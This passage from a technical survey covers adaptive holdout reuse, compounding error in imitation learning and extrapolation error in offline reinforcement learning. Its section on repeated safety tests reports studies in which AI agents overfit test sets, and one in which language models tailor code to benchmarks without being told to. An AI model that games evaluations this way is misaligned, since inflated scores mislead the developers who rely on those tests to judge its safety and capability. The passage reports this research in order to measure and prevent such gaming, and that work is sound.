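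The theorem's constants are large, however. Its guarantee would take about 7 million holdout examples for 1,000 questions with a margin of 5 points, a 5 per cent risk and a budget of one overfit. The experiments used a less cautious setting than the proof requires, and they show that the method can work with 10,000 examples, but without the formal guarantee.

### Counting what leaks

A simpler argument needs no noise. Suppose everything the analyst has learned from the holdout fits into $k$ bits, for example $k$ yes-or-no answers. Then there are at most $2^k$ possible records of what she learned, and each leads to one next question. If the holdout's answer to any single question is misleading with probability at most $\beta$, the answer to the question she asks is misleading with probability at most $2^k\beta$.

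With 10,000 holdout examples and a margin of 3 percentage points, the failure probability for a question fixed in advance is about 3 in 100 million. After 20 yes-or-no answers, it is at most 3.2 per cent. After 100 answers, keeping it to 5 per cent would require a margin of about 6 points.

If only $B$ of the $m$ answers report a problem, there are at most about $m^B$ possible records of answers, far fewer than $2^m$ when $B$ is small. An analyst who rarely overfits therefore learns little about the holdout, even after asking many questions.

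### How far any method can go

Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median*, summarise the costs of the different approaches. For $k$ questions and a fixed margin, they are roughly as follows:

| How the analyst gets her answers | Number of examples grows with |
|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance, plain averages | $\log k$ |
| Adaptive questions, fresh data for each | $k$ |
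| Adaptive questions, plain averages on reused data | $k$ |
| Adaptive questions, averages with noise added | $\sqrt{k}$ |
| Adaptive questions, an extremely slow algorithm | $\log k$, times the square root of the data's dimension |
| Confirmation only, with at most $\ell$ corrections | $\sqrt{\ell}\,\log k$ |

Because of the square root, $n$ examples can support about $n^2$ noisy answers. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about $n^3$ adaptive questions for every analyst and every distribution. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this limit to about $n^2$, so adding noise is close to the best any efficient algorithm can do.

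Both proofs construct an analyst who knows the true distribution but not which examples are in the holdout. Her questions rely on fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers designed to trace a pirated film to the customer who leaked it. In Hardt and Ullman's version, each round of roughly $n^2$ questions exposes one holdout example. She leaves that example out of later questions and continues until only a handful remain unknown. She can then easily find a question whose answer on the holdout is badly wrong. Encryption prevents the answering algorithm from using the values each question assigns to examples outside the holdout.

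The encryption requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers commonly assume that such functions exist. For data with about $n^2$ attributes or more, Steinke and Ullman proved their limit without any cryptographic assumption.

An analyst who already knows the true distribution doesn't need a holdout, so these results concern someone deliberately trying to defeat it. The evidence on ordinary users points to less overfitting. Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle's data-science competitions, where final scores on unused data often revealed overfitting to the public leaderboard. But a later analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions found little overfitting overall, and Recht and colleagues (2019) found that progress on popular image benchmarks mostly carried over to new test sets.

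### Repeated safety tests

The theory applies directly to a common practice in AI development. Suppose a company measures how often its chatbot complies with 5,000 dangerous requests, adjusts the training, measures again, and repeats this a hundred times. The chatbot's answer to one request doesn't affect which request comes next, so the distribution of requests stays fixed. The developers are the theory's adaptive analyst, since they adjust the training after seeing each result.

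The error of Feldman and Steinke's method depends on how much the results vary, so when failures are rare it is smaller than the error of earlier methods. For a chatbot that fails on 1 per cent of requests, it is about a tenth as large.

AI agents have begun to take over the analyst's role. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude develop machine-learning models on eight datasets. In one condition, the agent learned only whether each new model beat the best so far, which is one bit per attempt. It did at least as well on unseen data as when it received full scores. With 50 attempts and 5,000 test examples, the bit-counting argument gives a margin of 4.7 points for the seventh improvement. The measured gaps on the five classification datasets were between 0 and 1.9 points.

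Bertran and colleagues also provoked overfitting, by giving agents direct access to the test examples and telling them to maximise the score above all else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the test score was more than 10 per cent better than the score on unseen data. The researchers passed a description of at most 128 tokens (word fragments) to a new agent that could not see the test set. At all 38 of those checkpoints, the new agent failed to match the inflated score, while it fell short at only 6 of the other 64. A short description can convey a good general strategy, but it has no room for the details of thousands of test examples.

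Models may not need explicit instructions to cheat. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) treats a language model that repeatedly rewrites a program as the adaptive analyst. It reports that leading models tailor programs to a benchmark's particular configurations without being prompted to. The agents in Bertran and colleagues' main experiments could not see the test examples, which may explain much of the difference in results.

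Self-improving agents reuse tests even more heavily, because each result determines which version of the agent survives. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a rule for such agents called REUSE. The rule tells the agent only which change was accepted, if any, and divides the permitted risk of error among all possible records of past decisions. This is the same bit-counting argument, except that early rounds get more of the risk. A change proposed in the first round gets about fifty times the share it would get from an even split.

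They tested the rule on a system that classifies forest cover, with a language model proposing up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. With 2,000 test examples, accepting whichever change scored best led to 75 false acceptances (changes that brought no improvement on separate data) in 30 runs, or about 19 per cent of all acceptances. REUSE led to none, and the final systems had almost equal gains of 7.02 and 7.04 points.

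The experiment is weaker evidence about adaptivity than it appears from those figures, because a rule that split the risk evenly and ignored adaptivity also made no false acceptances. With 2,000 examples, that rule was too strict to make much progress and gained only 2.35 points. REUSE's clearest advantage was therefore that it accepted more good changes. Sun and colleagues leave controlling secondary measures, such as safety and cost, to future work.

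Adding more criteria can undermine the protection. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies benchmarks that score models on several criteria and let users weight them as they like. With a single criterion, a leaderboard that reports only clear new records needs a test set whose size grows with $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of submissions. With several criteria, many more submissions can be the best under some weighting, and each one releases information about the test set. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of $\log k$, the required size grows with $\sqrt{k}$ instead.

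Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions that randomly routed each question to one of two existing models. They combined the routings that seemed to work into a final submission. In one setup, the leaderboard revealed detailed scores for a submission unless an earlier one had matched or beaten it on every criterion. The final submission then ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95 per cent of trials on average. The figure was 49 per cent when the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem, but a safety evaluation that reports separate scores for, say, deception, cyberattacks and bias gives developers the more detailed kind of feedback.

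The safest option is still to test on fresh data. The simple guarantee in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires the developers to freeze each proposed update and then collect a new sample to test it.

### An accurate answer to the wrong question

All these methods keep the estimate of an average over a fixed distribution accurate, but that average may not be the one that matters. The faulty answers that best-of-500 sampling selects would get the same high proxy score on the training and holdout questions, so Thresholdout would correctly show that the score generalises, even though the answers are nearly worthless.

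For an agent that takes many steps, whether the theory applies depends on what counts as one example. In Sun and colleagues' framework, an example can be a whole task, scored by the system's result when it attempts that task from the start. The agent's actions change what it meets within a task but not which tasks the developers draw, so the theory holds. This requires that the developers can rerun the environment for every new version of the agent, and that the tasks met in use come from the same distribution as the test tasks, whatever the agent has done before.

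Thresholdout does apply to a record of past states. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 visits from when its doctors followed an old treatment policy. It wants to compare new policies by checking how often each would have chosen a treatment that experts approve. Thresholdout could estimate this approval rate for an enormous number of policies, even if the hospital designed each one in response to earlier estimates. But every estimate is an average over states that the old policy produced.

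Suppose one dangerous condition accounts for 0.1 per cent of the recorded visits, and a new policy always treats it wrongly but makes no other mistakes. The error rate on the holdout is about 0.1 per cent, which is correct for the old visits. If the new policy's choices let the condition develop more often, so that it accounts for 20 per cent of visits, the actual error rate is 20 per cent. The theory lets the hospital choose its questions adaptively but assumes that acting on the answers doesn't change the population.

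Importance weighting could in principle close the gap, because a weighted error rate is also an average over the old visits. The dangerous condition has a density ratio of 200, so a single error can count as 200. Thresholdout needs scores between 0 and 1, so the hospital would have to divide every score by 200 and shrink the margin by the same factor, which takes about 40,000 times as many visits. Feldman and Steinke's method needs far fewer visits, because the number required grows roughly in line with the coverage coefficient, which is about 41 here.

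Either way, the hospital first needs the density ratios. If it knows how often the old policy chose each treatment, it can weight a patient's whole history by multiplying the ratios for each decision. But these products grow quickly. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose the recorded treatment at each of ten visits, that history has a weight of 1,024.

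## How do an agent's errors change the states it meets later?

In the hospital example, a new policy changed the mix of conditions, but the experts' approval might also be a poor proxy for the patients' health. Researchers can use imitation learning to study the change in states alone. A learner receives recordings of an expert doing a task, such as driving, and tries to act as the expert would. The expert's action is the correct answer in each state, so the learner has no flawed score to exploit.

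The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats the recordings as ordinary training examples, with the states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. Developers can hold out some recordings and measure how often the learner's choice differs from the expert's. But if the learner drifts towards the edge of the road while driving, it gets a view that never occurs in a good driver's recordings.

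### From a 1 per cent error rate to 37 lost steps

Suppose the learner errs in 1 per cent of the expert's states and a run lasts 100 steps. If errors had no effect on later states, the learner would lose one step per run on average. Now suppose instead that it cannot recover, so that after its first error it gets every remaining step wrong. The chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is $0.01 \times 0.99^{t-1}$, and an error at that step costs $101 - t$ steps. The average loss is

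$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} 0.01 \times 0.99^{t-1}\,(101-t) \approx 37$$

When errors are rare, the loss grows roughly with the square of the number of steps in a run. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the learner loses 4.9 steps on average in a run of 100 and 18.8 in a run of 200. The longer run has twice as many opportunities for a first error, and that error spoils about twice as many steps on average.

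Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general bound of this kind. Let $H$ be the horizon and $\varepsilon$ the learner's average error rate on the expert's states, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Imagine that the learner and the expert start in the same state and have the same luck. They pass through identical states until the learner first chooses differently. Write $\varepsilon_t$ for the chance that it would choose differently in the state that the expert reaches at step $t$. By the union bound, the chance that the two have parted by step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$, which is at most $H\varepsilon$. After that the learner may pay the full cost at every step, so

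$$\text{extra cost} \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} H\varepsilon = H^2\varepsilon$$

Errors can accumulate in this way even when the learner sometimes recovers by luck. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. The example's formula corresponds to a case where a second error cancels the first. With a 1 per cent error rate and 100 steps, the learner still gets about 29 items wrong.

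A holdout of individual states from the expert's recordings, however large, would confirm the 1 per cent but not reveal the 29 or the 37.

### DAgger

More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. With behaviour cloning, the controller did not fall less often per lap as a human expert recorded more laps, because the laps were much alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the recordings did not include being pressed against one. The learner often ended up in that position and stayed there.

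Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task with its current policy, and the developers record the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action she would have taken.
4. The developers add the labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
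5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best in validation.

After 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, the kart no longer fell off the track. Ross and colleagues also tried DAgger on handwriting recognition, where the program reads a word letter by letter and uses each guess to help with the next. DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent in this task. An early error does less damage here because the program's guesses don't change the image of the next letter.

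Every new policy changes the states again, so it isn't obvious that the procedure should work. The proof uses online learning theory, which allows the data to keep changing, even if an adversary chooses it. In each round, the learner chooses a policy before seeing its loss. Regret here means the learner's average loss minus that of the best single policy in hindsight, and a no-regret algorithm drives it to zero over many rounds.

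In DAgger, the loss in round $i$ is the error rate on the states that policy $i$ itself reached. Retraining on the whole collection means choosing the policy that would have done best so far, which is a no-regret algorithm if the loss function is suitably curved. After $N$ rounds,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\text{error of policy } i \text{ on its own states}\right) \le \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$$

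where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the collected states and $\gamma_N$ is the average regret. At least one of the $N$ policies does no worse than the average, so it has a low error rate on the states that it produces itself. The number of rounds required grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

A low error rate helps more when errors are recoverable. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over right after it. If the learner's error rate on the states it visits is $\varepsilon$, its extra loss over $H$ steps is at most $uH\varepsilon$. With $u = 3$, a 1 per cent error rate and 100 steps, the extra loss is at most 3. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound is again quadratic in $H$.

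DAgger requires an expert to label the states the learner reaches, including ones the expert would never get into. For Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could label 5,000 examples per round. A human expert's time is more expensive. Without an expert, the real outcomes of the learner's actions can sometimes provide the correction. The learner also has to actually make its mistakes, which was harmless in the racing game because the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track.

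### Is quadratic growth unavoidable?

Ross and Bagnell's bound describes what can happen to a learner with a given error rate, but leaves open whether a better algorithm could avoid the problem. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that behaviour cloning copies the expert perfectly after a single demonstration in the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that their bound was tight.

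Rajaraman and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every algorithm. Suppose the environment has $|S|$ possible states and the learner sees $N$ demonstrations. For any learner, there is a task in which it falls short of the expert by at least about

$$\frac{|S|\,H^2}{N}$$

Some states will not appear in the demonstrations, so the learner has no information about what the expert would do there or where each action leads. In the worst case, a wrong guess in one of those states makes the learner fail for the rest of the run.

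The limit holds even if the learner can act in the environment for $N$ runs and ask the expert what to do in each state, as DAgger does. Behaviour cloning already reaches this limit when the expert is deterministic, meaning she always takes the same action in the same state. So in the worst case, asking the expert during the learner's own runs is no better than copying her recordings. DAgger's advantage depends on the learner being able to recover from its mistakes.

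Learners do better when they know which states follow from each action. Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm for this case, and its loss grows at most as $H^{3/2}$ instead of $H^2$.

### When the horizon makes no difference

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) reached a much more favourable conclusion about behaviour cloning. They analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. The penalties over a run add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner would make the expert's whole sequence of choices, so training favours policies that reproduce complete runs.

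A short calculation shows why the horizon can drop out. Suppose there are $M$ candidate policies, all deterministic, and one of them is the expert's. Consider a candidate that would depart from the expert at some point in a run with probability $p$. The chance that it matches all $n$ demonstrations at every step is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. A single mismatch gives a deterministic candidate an infinite penalty, so training eliminates it. By the union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that survives has

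$$p \le \frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidates, 2,000 demonstrations and a 5 per cent risk, $p$ is at most 0.84 per cent. If the total reward for a run is between 0 and $R$, the learner loses at most 0.84 per cent of $R$ on average. The horizon does not appear in the formula, because a longer run has more chances for error but also more chances to expose a bad candidate during training.

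The same reasoning yields a holdout test that remains valid when the learner acts. Developers can count the held-out runs in which the learner's choice would have differed from the expert's at least once, rather than counting errors in individual states. The runs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the learner and the expert meet the same states until their choices first differ. The share of held-out runs with a difference therefore estimates the share of runs in which the learner will depart from the expert when it acts. In the example with a 1 per cent error rate, that share would be 63 per cent. The learner may therefore lose up to 63 steps per run on average, a cautious estimate of the true figure of 37.

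The result of Foster and colleagues does not contradict the quadratic limit, because it depends on several conditions:

- The expert's policy must be among the candidates.
- The learner must use one rule throughout the run. If each step needs its own rule, as Rajaraman and colleagues allow, the number of candidates grows exponentially with the horizon, and $\ln M$ grows in proportion to it.
- The total reward must stay bounded as runs get longer. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R = H$ and the loss grows linearly.
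- The expert must be deterministic for the linear rate to hold in general. If she sometimes chooses at random, quadratic growth can return.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, querying the expert during learning cannot improve on this form of behaviour cloning. They still think that methods such as DAgger probably help in practice, and that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain why. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the horizon once they put the rewards on a common scale.

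### When small errors grow exponentially

The calculation requires the learner to match the expert exactly. That's possible when the action is a chess move or a word, but a steering angle of 4.98 degrees instead of 5.00 counts as a departure. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give an example where the learner's average error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, yet its chance of an exact match stays at zero. Then $p$ is 1, so the bound on whole runs is useless, and the learner's performance depends on whether small deviations fade or grow.

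If the environment can be unstable without good control, an agent's errors can grow very fast. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for any algorithm that learns only from the expert's recordings, there are tasks in which the error when acting for $H$ steps is about $2^H$ times the error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. At that rate, an error of one millionth grows to about 1 after 20 steps.

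Their more surprising result is that errors can compound even in environments where disturbances die out quickly, both when nobody is in control and when the expert is. If the learner's policy is smooth and any randomness in it is the same in every state, the error can grow by a factor of at least $1.05^H$, again up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 131.

The proof uses two environments that look identical in the expert's recordings, because the expert is never displaced in the one direction where they differ. Let $a$ be the strength of the learner's reaction to a displacement in that direction. With one choice of the proof's parameters, a learner that matches the recordings multiplies the displacement at each step by $1.5 + a$ in the first environment and by $-0.875 + a$ in the second. The displacement shrinks only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, a range of width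 2. The two multipliers are always 2.375 apart, so for any value of $a$, the displacement grows in at least one environment. A learner that did nothing would avoid this growth in both environments, but it would not match the expert.

Knowing the reward for every state and action would not solve this, so the result also covers methods that learn the value of actions from recorded data. These methods also overestimate the value of actions missing from the data.

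Simchowitz and colleagues trained a learner on a simulated system of this kind. During training, its error on held-out expert data fell, but its error when acting rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy they tested, because the system damps disturbances on its own.

The horizon-free and exponential results are compatible because they make different assumptions. Foster and colleagues' guarantee holds however the environment responds to errors, but it requires exact matches. Simchowitz and colleagues allow approximate matches, and their worst cases occur only when the learner doesn't know how the environment works and the recordings cover too narrow a range of states. A learner that knew the environment could restrict itself to policies that keep it stable, and ordinary behaviour cloning also avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are spread widely enough. The worst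 cases also need not be typical. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested has continuous actions, and its error did not grow with the horizon.

### Action chunks and deliberate disturbances

Robotics engineers had already adopted a technique that can prevent this growth, called action chunking. The learner observes the state, predicts a sequence of actions, and carries out several of them before observing again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that if the environment damps disturbances by itself, sufficiently long chunks keep the total error within a constant multiple of the error on the expert's data, whatever the horizon. In the environments that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed, a displacement grows because the learner reacts to it. The learner does not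 react during a chunk, so the displacement has time to fade.

The learner has to execute the whole chunk of actions, because predicting a long sequence and executing only its first action does not give the same protection. The environment also has to be stable without feedback. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that lacks this property, Zhang and colleagues found that chunking was disastrous.

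For unstable environments, Zhang and colleagues propose changing the data. The developers add random disturbances to the expert's actions while she performs the task, but record the actions she intended. The learner trains on these recordings and on undisturbed runs, so it learns how to recover from small deviations. Zhang and colleagues proved that, if the environment and the policies are smooth, the total error then grows at most in proportion to the horizon. In HalfCheetah, the method performed about as well as DAgger. It needs only one round of data collection, in which the learner doesn't have to act. But the expert has to work while her actions are being disturbed, which they acknowledge may be undesirable for robots that do delicate work.

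Chunking helps in real robotics for more than one reason. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of using recordings of human demonstrators. A single-step policy chooses each action from the current observation. A delayed policy also chooses a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. The table gives success rates in per cent on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated robot-arm tasks, and on three harder tasks from the Robomimic benchmark.

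| Tasks | Single-step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy did better than chunking even though it makes a decision at every step. This is evidence against the common explanation that chunking succeeds because it reduces the number of decisions, and so the number of opportunities for error.

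Lazzati and colleagues found that human actions were easiest to predict from observations about half a second old. One reason is that people pause, for example to make sure they have a firm grip on a drawer handle. The scene barely changes during the pause, so a single-step policy has no information about how long the pause has lasted. This explains only part of the benefit of chunking. In several tasks, single-step policies predicted held-out demonstrations about as accurately as policies that used delayed observations, but they succeeded much less often than chunking policies when performing the tasks themselves.

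Lazzati and colleagues attribute part of that gap to compounding error. An older observation was made when the learner had strayed less, so it is more like the states in the recordings. They proved that in smooth environments, if the learner can predict the expert's actions $k$ steps ahead, the error grows by a factor of at most about $(k+1)^{H/k}$ over a horizon of $H$ steps, both for chunks of length $k$ and for a delay of $k$. For a single-step policy, the factor can be $2^H$. With $H = 100$ and $k = 50$, the first factor is about 2,600 and the second is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

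On the Robomimic tasks, a fixed delay did worse than chunking, but choosing a new random delay at each step made up most of the difference. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a policy trained on chunks works like an ensemble, a group of predictors that is more reliable than any one of its members. Training several separate policies and combining them raised the success rate on Transport from 12.6 to 41.5 per cent. Random delays also matched or beat chunking on three tasks with a real robot arm. All these experiments used 15 to 20 actions per second, and at 50 to 60 per second delayed policies did worse than chunking.

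## What goes wrong when values are learned from a fixed dataset?

An imitation learner has no information about which of the expert's actions were good. Hospital records and driving logs often include outcomes as well as actions, so an agent could in principle learn from them to do better than the doctors and drivers recorded in them. Offline reinforcement learning aims to do this. A reinforcement learning agent learns to collect as much reward as possible over a series of decisions. In the offline version, it learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything out during training.

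Each record contains a state $s$, an action $a$, the reward $r$ that followed, and the next state $s'$. The agent uses these records to learn $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. A discount factor $\gamma$, such as 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. $Q$ is a frozen proxy because it receives no new data while the agent optimises it.

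No record shows the total reward that the best possible behaviour would have earned. Q-learning, a standard method, therefore trains each estimate towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The agent trains each value estimate to match the recorded reward plus its own estimate for the best action in the next state. Training estimates on other estimates is called bootstrapping.

### One overrated action

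Suppose an agent in state A can either stop, which earns 5 and ends the run, or go on to state B, which earns nothing yet. In B, one action has been tried before, and it earns 4 and ends the run. The other action has never been tried. It would earn 0, but the agent's neural network happens to estimate its value at 10.

| State and action | Times in the data | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
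| A, stop | 5,000 | 5 | 5 |
| A, go on to B | 5,000 | 3.6 | 9 |
| B, familiar action | 5,000 | 4 | 4 |
| B, untried action | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The maximum in the target picks the untried action, so the learned value of going on to B is 0.9 × 10 = 9 instead of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The agent goes to B, takes the untried action and earns nothing, when it could have stopped and earned 5. The dataset has 5,000 accurate records of going from A to B, and adding a million more would not change the estimate.

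Testing on held-out recorded steps would not reveal the problem either. The learned value of every recorded action equals its target exactly, so the error would be zero.

In this example the learned value of going on to B settles at 9, but a learned value can also grow without limit. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) explains that this can happen because raising a network's estimate for one action also tends to raise its estimates for similar actions. Suppose a recorded action earns 1 and returns the agent to the same state, so its true value is 10. If the network always rates an untried action 20 per cent higher than the recorded one, each round of training replaces the estimate $Q$ with $1 + 0.9 \times 1.2\,Q$. Starting from zero, the estimate passes 10 in the eighth round and reaches about 27,000 after 100.

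### Extrapolation error

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They gave three related causes:

- Some state-action pairs are missing from the data, so their estimates depend on whatever similar data exist and on how the network generalises.
- When chance affects the next state, a limited number of records gives a distorted picture of how likely each next state is.
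- Training fits the common pairs in the data most closely, and the new policy may mainly use other pairs.

Reweighting the records could help with the last cause, but not if the records lack pairs that the new policy uses. The hospital with no records of older patients had the same problem.

Fujimoto and colleagues used DDPG, a standard algorithm, to train offline agents on three kinds of data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The first was a million varied steps that another agent had gathered during its own training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions. The second came from an agent that was still learning, and the offline agent trained on the same records at the same time but didn't choose any of the actions. The third was a million steps from an agent that had already learned the task.

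In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that gathered the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew out of control. When trained on the expert's data, the offline agent soon began to prefer actions the expert would not have taken. The second case rules out a difference in data or algorithm as the explanation. An agent that acts on its errors can correct them in a way that a passive agent cannot.

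The overrated actions tend to be close to the largest possible size. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compared recorded actions with the actions that had the highest learned value on four simulated control datasets. Each action is a list of numbers, such as the force on each joint, and its size can be expressed as a share of the maximum. The recorded actions averaged between 0.62 and 0.84 of the maximum, and the highest-valued ones between 0.95 and 0.99.

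This happens because common neural networks extend their predictions in roughly straight lines beyond the data. If the estimate is rising where the data end, it keeps rising, and its maximum is at the limit of what the robot can do. The proxy $x$ failed in the same way, since it was accurate between 0 and 5 but led the optimiser to choose 200. Layer normalisation, a common technique that bounds the network's output, barely changed the result.

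The networks in this measurement had learned only from recorded actions, with no maximum in the target. So choosing the highest-valued action after training is enough to cause the problem, though bootstrapping from overrated actions makes it worse.

### Staying close to the data

The most direct remedy is to stop the agent from considering unfamiliar actions. Fujimoto and colleagues' algorithm, BCQ, trains a second network to propose actions like those in the data for each state, adjusts the proposals slightly, and takes the one with the highest value. This is close to behaviour cloning when there is a single unadjusted proposal, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when proposals and adjustments are unlimited.

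In the two-state example, such an agent would consider only the familiar action in B. It would value going there at 3.6, so it would stop for 5 instead. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a simple version of the method does at least as well as the policy that gathered the data, starting from any recorded state, if nothing in the environment is random and the data consist of complete runs. In their experiments, BCQ matched or beat the data-gathering policy on every task. It did much better than the demonstrator in one dataset, an expert whose actions were replaced by random ones 30 per cent of the time and disturbed by noise the rest of the time.

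Gulcehre and colleagues limit how often the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value. They first train a network to estimate the value of continuing to act as the data-gathering policy did, which requires no estimates for untried actions. The agent picks the highest-valued action only when deployed. That choice can still be an overrated action, so they also train the network to rank recorded actions from successful runs above the alternatives.

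Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, lowers the estimates themselves. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Write $\pi$ for the new policy and $\pi_0$ for the one that gathered the data. To the usual training error, CQL adds the penalty

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

Training then pushes down the values of actions that the new policy favours and pushes up those of actions in the data. If each action has its own separate estimate, the two forces balance at

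$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

The fraction is the density ratio. If the new policy chooses an action half the time and the data contain it 5 per cent of the time, the action's estimated value falls by $9\alpha$. Averaged over the new policy's actions, the reduction is $\alpha(C-1)$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient in that state. If an action never occurs in the data, no recorded outcome offsets the reduction.

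Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value is below its true value with high probability. For simplicity, their proof assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in the data. On many of their test tasks, CQL earned two to five times as much reward as earlier methods.

### A guarantee for pessimism

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) works out what pessimism can guarantee. Its algorithm lowers each estimate by a margin $\Gamma$ at least as large as the estimate's error, then chooses the action with the highest result.

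For a single decision the proof is short. Let $\mu(a)$ be an action's true value, $\hat\mu(a)$ its estimate, $a^*$ the best action and $\hat a$ the agent's choice. Then

$$\mu(\hat a) \ge \hat\mu(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \ge \hat\mu(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \ge \mu(a^*) - 2\Gamma(a^*)$$

The first and last steps hold because no error exceeds its margin, and the middle step because the agent chose the highest reduced estimate. The agent therefore loses at most twice the margin of the best action, however uncertain the other estimates are.

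Suppose one action is worth 1 and appears 100 times in the data, while 50 others are worth 0 and appear once each. If every recorded outcome includes noise with a standard deviation of 1, an agent that chooses the action with the highest estimated value will almost always choose a worthless one, because the highest of the 50 worthless actions' estimates averages about 2.2. If it first subtracts three standard errors from each estimate, it will make that mistake less than 1 per cent of the time.

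For a series of $H$ decisions, the bound becomes

$$\text{loss} \le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1) + \dots + \Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\right]$$

where the average is over the states and actions that the best policy $\pi^*$ would produce. The data need to cover only that policy's path, even though the agent doesn't know in advance which path it is. For environments in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features, Jin and colleagues showed how to calculate valid margins. They also proved that no method can do much better in that setting, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and the horizon.

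### Good coverage of features may not be enough

Most real problems have too many states for the data to include them all. Agents therefore describe states and actions by features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and assume that what they learn about the features also applies to states not in the data. In ordinary prediction, if the correct answer is a linear function of $d$ features and the examples vary enough in every feature, a moderate number of examples gives accurate predictions even on a different distribution.

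Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that this does not extend to a series of decisions. They assumed that the value of every policy is exactly linear in the $d$ features and that the data cover all the features as evenly as possible. Even so, for any algorithm there is an environment in which estimating a policy's value to a fixed accuracy requires on the order of

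$$\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^H$$

records. With 20 features and 10 decisions, that is about 10 billion. With a single decision, the formula gives only 10.

The cause is bootstrapping. A small error in the estimates for the last step enters the targets for the step before, where fitting the features can enlarge it, and the same happens at each earlier step. This can happen even when the environment isn't enormous. Wang and colleagues' examples have two actions and a number of states roughly proportional to $d \times H$.

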